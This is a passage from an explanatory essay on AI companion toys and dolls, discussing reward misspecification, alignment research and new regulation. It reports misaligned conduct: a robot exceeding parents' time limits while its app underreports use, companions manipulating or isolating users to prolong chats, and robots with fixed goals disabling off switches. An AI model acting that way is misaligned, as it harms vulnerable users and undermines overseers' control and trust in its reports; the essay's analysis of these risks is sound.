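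Parents could not rely on the Miko robot to keep to a time limit. Murray and colleagues paid for its subscription and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, with a break every 15 minutes. The robot kept going anyway, because the setting applied only to the children's section of the phone app. In a week when they used the robot for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes, which would have suggested to a parent that the limit was working.

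Curio gives parents more information. "Parents are always in the driver's seat!" it told the television station KTVU in *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, and it pointed out that it asks for their consent and lets them delete their child's data. Murray and colleagues found its transcripts complete and fairly accurate, but Common Sense Media found that some of the transcripts and alerts it saw came late or had words missing. Even with a perfect transcript, a parent would have to read it to learn that the rocket had begun to object to bedtime, and by then the child would already have heard the objection.

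### When the company closes

Embodied, a Californian company, made Moxie, a talking robot for children of roughly primary-school age, and presented it as a friend who would help them with their feelings. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a round of funding had fallen through. Moxie's conversation depended on remote servers, so the $799 robot would soon stop talking. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer, which was some help to families who knew how to install it.

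The loss wasn't caused by a fault in the robot. If anything, a better Moxie would have been harder to lose, since children are more upset at losing a companion they enjoy. The families had bought a companion that depended on its maker staying solvent, and neither the character nor the product was designed for the possibility that it wouldn't. Hyodol's owners are in a similar position when welfare centres run out of funding, but an adult can at least understand what a budget is. Few buyers would think to ask what happens if the maker closes until they had seen it happen.

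Common Sense Media found that toys marketed as always available may limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who talks to one for two hours a day will reach that limit in 15 days. The parents must then pay or explain to the child why the toy won't answer until the first of the next month.

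## What can supply the missing conditions?

A parent surprised by a toy's monthly limit will check for one before buying another toy. People supply many missing conditions this way, by adding a rule after something goes wrong.

### Adding rules

Rules work well when the harm is easy to name and the rule needs few exceptions. A toy for four-year-olds doesn't need to explain how to light a match, so FoloToy lost nothing by stopping its bear from explaining it. Plain instructions also reduced gaming in nearly every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.

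But a rule covers only what its writer foresaw, and each new rule tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose ten common kinds of bad reply make up half of a toy's harmful answers, and a thousand rare kinds share the other half equally. Fixing the ten common kinds would halve the number of harmful answers, but fixing ten rare kinds would remove only another 0.5% of the original total, and someone would have to find them first.

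Rules can also conflict. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and nobody will test them all. "Comfort a sad child" and "don't talk about death" are both sensible rules, but they conflict when a child is sad because their hamster has died.

A rule also leaves the reason for the bad behaviour in place. If a firm rewards long conversations but forbids Pip to say "one more thing", training will favour the next most effective way to prolong them, perhaps a small sigh. The firm would do better to change the reward.

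### Treating the request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a machine should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it. This evidence is reliable only for the situations she had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and he may drive into it if he takes her reward literally. With inverse reward design, Rob works out which purposes could have led Alice to write that reward. On her maps, a purpose that penalised lava and one that ignored it would have led to the same behaviour, so her reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

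Write *w*\* for what the designer wants, *w* for the reward she writes and *M* for the world she has in mind. The method assumes that

*P*(*w* | *w*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(β*V*),

where *V* is how good the behaviour that *w* produces in *M* is, judged by *w*\*, and β is how skilled she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*\*, given the *w* she wrote. An exact answer would require comparing *w* with every other reward she could have written, so the researchers used approximations. Their robot then took the route that did best under the worst of the plausible purposes.

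Suppose the maker of the widower's doll rewards it for chatting and tests it only during the day. The purposes "chat at all hours" and "chat, but let him sleep" fit those tests equally well. Say talking at three in the morning is worth 1 under the first purpose and −10 under the second, while silence is worth 0 under both. A doll that plans for the worst case keeps quiet at that hour, as the widower wanted, although nobody mentioned sleep.

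He might also fall at three in the morning and call out, which the tests didn't cover either. If answering could be worth 100 or −10, the same doll stays silent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a robot which avoids lava in this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold. With even odds, a doll that used plain averages would make the right choice on both nights, since chatter averages −4.5 and answering the fall averages 45. But someone would first have to tell it that answering a fall might be worth 100.

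Worst-case planning also depends on which reference point counts as zero. The researchers compared several and found that the results differed substantially. Rob can usually drive round the lava, but a doll can't avoid the night, so its maker has to decide what the doll should do by default when it is unsure.

The experiments used small grids with lava on 5 per cent of the test squares. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than literal ones, even when they had no lava sensor and had to rely on raw readings. All the robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target. A companion that sorts everything its user says into "chat", "request" and "goodbye" might similarly mislabel a cry of pain.

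The method also can't discover a purpose that isn't among the candidates, so if none of them includes sleep, inference won't add it. This is probably less of an obstacle now than in 2017, because a language model could easily list sleep, friends and falls as things to consider.

### Learning the goal by working together

In an assistance game, a person and a machine have the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The machine therefore does well by learning what the person wants, using their actions as well as their words.

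This also gives the machine a reason to accept being stopped. Conn describes related work by Russell and his colleagues showing that a robot with a fixed objective will disable its off switch. A robot that is unsure of its objective lets the person use the switch, because the person's wish to use it suggests that the robot's plan is bad. Similarly, a companion could treat "goodnight" as evidence that the conversation is no longer worth having. But this only works if the machine assumes that people usually know what is good for them. A companion that assumed lonely people don't know what is good for them might discount the widower's goodbyes.

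For years, researchers could solve such games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house. The pair gains a point for each correct action and loses one for each wrong action.

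A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the house and the player's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

Human participants built the same house once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the new assistant 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. In simulations, the new assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitator built about 3 per cent. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

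The widower would like a doll that learned that well from being hushed once. But the Minecraft player has a blueprint, so a program can count the correct blocks, and there is no similar plan for the widower's old age or count of how much less lonely he is. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a chatbot might learn in the same way, with one language model playing a user with a task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, though the judge's verdict would be another proxy, and they present the idea as future work.

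In one failed attempt to make the signal clearer, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building. A companion rewarded only for its own share of the widower's comfort would have a similar reason to keep his friends away.

### Asking

A maker who isn't sure what a buyer means can ask. Suppose "child-like" means playful with probability 0.6 and needing care with probability 0.4. A doll that matches what the buyer meant scores 10, a mismatch scores −10, and asking a question subtracts 1.

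Guessing "playful" is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A guess with confidence *p* is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, so guessing beats asking only when *p* is above 0.95. A product team that feels 97 per cent sure when it should be 60 per cent sure won't ask, and will average 2 instead of 9.

Asking is worth 9 only if the buyer knows the answer. If what he says he wants suits him only 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5, and below 65 per cent it is worth less than guessing. Twenty questions would subtract 20, more than a perfect match is worth, so the maker should ask only those that could change the doll. These probably include "Do you go out in the evenings?" but not "What's your favourite colour?"

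Language models have tended to ask for clarification too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models typically recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less often.

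Su and Cardie think training rewards models for answers that people rate as helpful, which discourages the models from showing doubt. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and other models that their developers have since replaced, so newer ones may ask for clarification more often. The test questions were trivia, where a wrong guess is easy to correct because the user can reply, "No, the 1999 one." Rarely asking for clarification may be almost right for trivia but quite wrong for a doll that someone will live with.

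Similar problems have appeared in longer tasks. According to the review of earlier studies in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten language models asked too few questions on one benchmark, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. On another, models using software tools tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. A companion that manages the widower's calendar might assume he is free on Thursday instead of asking him.

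Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed a way for household robots to decide when to ask for help, described in *Robots That Ask For Help*. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model scores the possible actions. The robot asks for help if more than one scores above a threshold, which the researchers set using example situations so that the robot succeeds at a chosen rate. That rate is guaranteed only on average, and only if new situations resemble the examples. The method also needs correct answers to compare with, which are easier to find for choosing a bowl than for how much a doll should mind being left.

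### When the answer changes

A buyer may need to live with a doll before he can answer, so a maker should ask again after a week or two. But by then Pip may have changed the widower's answers, just as it could change his ratings.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show formally that methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them. They also compare eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious.

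Pip can't adapt when the widower discovers that he enjoys being needed if it must serve only what he wanted at the start. But if it must satisfy whatever he wants at the end, it gains by making him easy to satisfy. Pip's maker could record his early answers, ask again after he has spent some time away from Pip, and have a person look into any large difference. Someone other than Pip could then see the change, though this wouldn't settle which answer is right.

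### Written principles

The companies that develop general models also supply conditions, in documents that describe how the models should behave. In the Model Spec and the constitution, respectively, OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to look for the intention behind a request. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider a person's deeper goals, unstated standards and well-being.

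Both documents also discuss reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, to discourage behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It says Claude can support someone who depends on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. A model that followed either document well should encourage the widower to go to his card game.

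A firm that builds on these models can still give them a persona. Under Anthropic's constitution, the firm can choose another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, which would cover the widower's chest pain. Hyodol's line about waiting all day is harder to classify. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere claims, not performances such as role-play. A woman who knows the doll has a speaker inside it may enjoy the line as a performance, but someone with dementia may take it as fact.

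These principles are more general than a list of forbidden topics, so they can apply to cases that nobody foresaw. But they are still a specification, which a model can learn imperfectly. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o. A persona prompt can also conflict with the principles. Pip's writer said that Pip never wants Grandad to feel alone, and a model has to reconcile that with encouraging him to go out. A firm that dislikes the result can switch to a model whose developer has no such principles.

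### Measuring whether people are better off

A maker could also find out how a companion affects people's lives. For example, it could randomly give half its new users a doll that says "I waited for you all day" and the other half one that asks whether they had a nice time. After three months, someone other than the doll would ask both groups about their sleep, visitors, outings and loneliness. Random assignment would deal with the change of season that makes the six-month Hyodol results so hard to interpret.

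Such a trial would need to be large. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions produced one more case of wanting more while liking less for every 23 people. If a fifth of people would show this pattern anyway, a maker would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size. This is possible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 3,500 people, but a small toy company may not be able to afford it.

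Rare harms are even harder to find before sale. If one user in 500 stops leaving the house because of a companion, a trial of 300 people has a 55 per cent chance of including no such user. The maker therefore has to keep checking for harm once the product is on sale. It could release each update to a random half of its users first, then compare the two halves, especially the users doing worst.

This burdens users too, because somebody has to record when the widower sleeps and who visits him, and he may find that more intrusive than a doll that cries. The measure can also become a target. If the firm trains Pip to increase the number of outings, Pip may nag him to walk round the block in the rain. It would be safer to use the results only to decide whether to release or withdraw a version, and not as a training reward. Even then, a firm that tries enough versions and keeps the one with the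 most outings is still optimising for outings.

### China's rules

A firm that profits from long conversations may be reluctant to run such a trial or act on the results. Law can impose conditions that a firm has no commercial reason to adopt. According to Courthouse News' *Like my lover Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions*, China is the first major jurisdiction with specific rules for immersive AI that simulates romantic or family bonds.

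China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers must not design a service to replace social contact or induce addiction, or pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by carrying on the conversation. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users how long they have been on it.

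Pip's "one more thing" seems to break the rule on leaving, at least after a clear goodbye. A provider might argue that "I should go to bed soon" isn't a request to leave. The rule doesn't cover Hyodol's greeting, since the doll says it when its owner comes home. A man who talks to his companion for an hour and fifty minutes, six times a day, would never get the two-hour reminder.

An earlier draft was much stricter about grandchild-like companions. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) proposed to forbid services that simulate an older user's relatives. It didn't specify whether this meant only imitations of real relatives or also an invented grandchild. The final text has no such ban. In the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the article on older users requires providers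 to guide these users in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Another article encourages using such services to keep older people company.

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* describes the change as part of a more pragmatic approach. The change seems reasonable for someone like the woman who comforted her doll after its nightmare but knew what it was. But the draft's ban would have done more for a person with dementia who might mistake a machine for her grandson.

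The final rules ban virtual relatives and partners for minors, so a firm can't offer a six-year-old a virtual little brother. It is less clear whether they also ban a "best buddy", because they prohibit virtual intimate relationships and give relatives and partners only as examples. Firms need a parent's consent to provide other human-like services to a child under 14.

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that when the rules took effect, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built, about ten days after announcing it. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The rules restrict services that foster dependence but don't ban personas for adults. Removing the personas was a quick way to comply, but it caused a sudden loss for people who were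 already attached.

ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built around chatting with personas. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" require users to verify their age. Its mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or tutors, but children can avoid that mode by registering with an adult's details.

Providers must also file safety assessments, for example before they launch a service and when it reaches a million registered users. The assessments cover users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider handles emergencies, but Just Security points out that there is no category for emotional dependence. A firm could therefore complete every section without measuring dependence, the main thing the rules are meant to prevent. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is little money for a large company, though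 the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

### Rules elsewhere

American laws deal mainly with suicide, sexual content and the protection of minors. According to Just Security, California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have procedures to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and guard against sexually explicit material. None of these rules would stop Pip from talking the widower out of his card game, as long as it was clear that Pip was a machine.

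Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 come closer to addressing the problem. For minors, they cover manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. Miko 3's daily gems and the frightened face it shows when a child wants to leave seem like the tactics legislators had in mind, though whether the laws apply to a particular toy depends on their definitions. Adults get no similar protection, and Just Security notes that no American statute for adults resembles China's general rule against inducing dependence.

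The European Union's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires manufacturers to assess a toy's hazards before they sell it. For digital toys, this includes risks to children's mental health where appropriate. The rule makes the manufacturer, who knows the product best, responsible for finding the missing conditions. But it leaves open how to test whether a talking bear harms a child's mental health, and the market could change a lot in the four years before the regulation applies. The regulation also covers only products for children's play, so it excludes a grandchild-like doll made for older adults.

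Two UK government consultations have closed, but neither has yet given toy makers any new duties. The call for evidence on toy safety closed on 6 October 2026. According to SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms*, it asked about the costs and benefits of following the EU's approach, whether to keep recognising EU requirements, and how AI is changing the risks to consumers. The other consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, covered possible age restrictions on AI chatbots and limits on addictive design, and officials are analysing the responses. Some toy makers would welcome clearer duties, including Paul Clarke, the founder of the British company Play Tech AI. He has warned that some of the products now in development are unsafe, IBTimes UK reports.
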